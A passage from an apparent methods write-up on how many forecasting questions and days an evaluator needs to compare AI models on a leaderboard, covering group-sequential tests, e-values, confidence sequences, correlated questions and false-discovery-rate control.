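| Plan | Questions needed | Day reached at 36 a day |
|---|---|---|
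| One test on a planned date | 785 | 52 |
| Five planned tests with strict early limits | 807 | 53 |
| Any night, e-value with the ideal stake | about 1,050 | 63 |
| Any night, confidence sequence | about 1,500 | 81 |

The plan with five tests comes from medical trials, where researchers want to stop early if a treatment clearly works or does harm. O'Brien and Fleming proposed its limits in 1979. The gap must exceed 4.56 standard errors at the first test but only 2.04 at the last. Early stopping is rare unless the gap is very large, so the plan needs only about 3% more questions than a single test.

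The ideal stake depends on the size of the gap, which the evaluator has to guess. If the stake is too small, the money grows slowly, and if it is too large, unlucky questions lose too much of it. A confidence sequence doesn't require this guess, but it takes almost twice as many questions as a single test.

Continuous checking finds large gaps earlier. If the true gap were 0.03, the confidence sequence in the table would usually detect it after about 210 questions, on day 25, while an evaluator with one planned test would wait until day 52. Continuous checking is therefore useful for detecting a serious decline, but it slows the ranking of neighbouring models, which was already too slow for most release intervals.

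If ten forecasting questions concern the same election, the first outcome may reveal the other nine and make the later bets unfair. With either tool, the evaluator should treat all ten as one bet and settle it on their combined score. The evaluator should also add questions to the test in order of their scheduled closing dates, so that early "yes" resolutions do not trigger a false verdict.

A leaderboard compares many pairs of models, and repeats the comparisons on many nights. *False Discovery Rate Control with E-values* (2022) adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values and proves that it controls the false-discovery rate however the tests depend on each other, including when pairs share a model. This again requires a stricter threshold. With 36 pairs and a 5% false-discovery rate, a difference would need an e-value of 720 instead of 20 if it were the only one detected.
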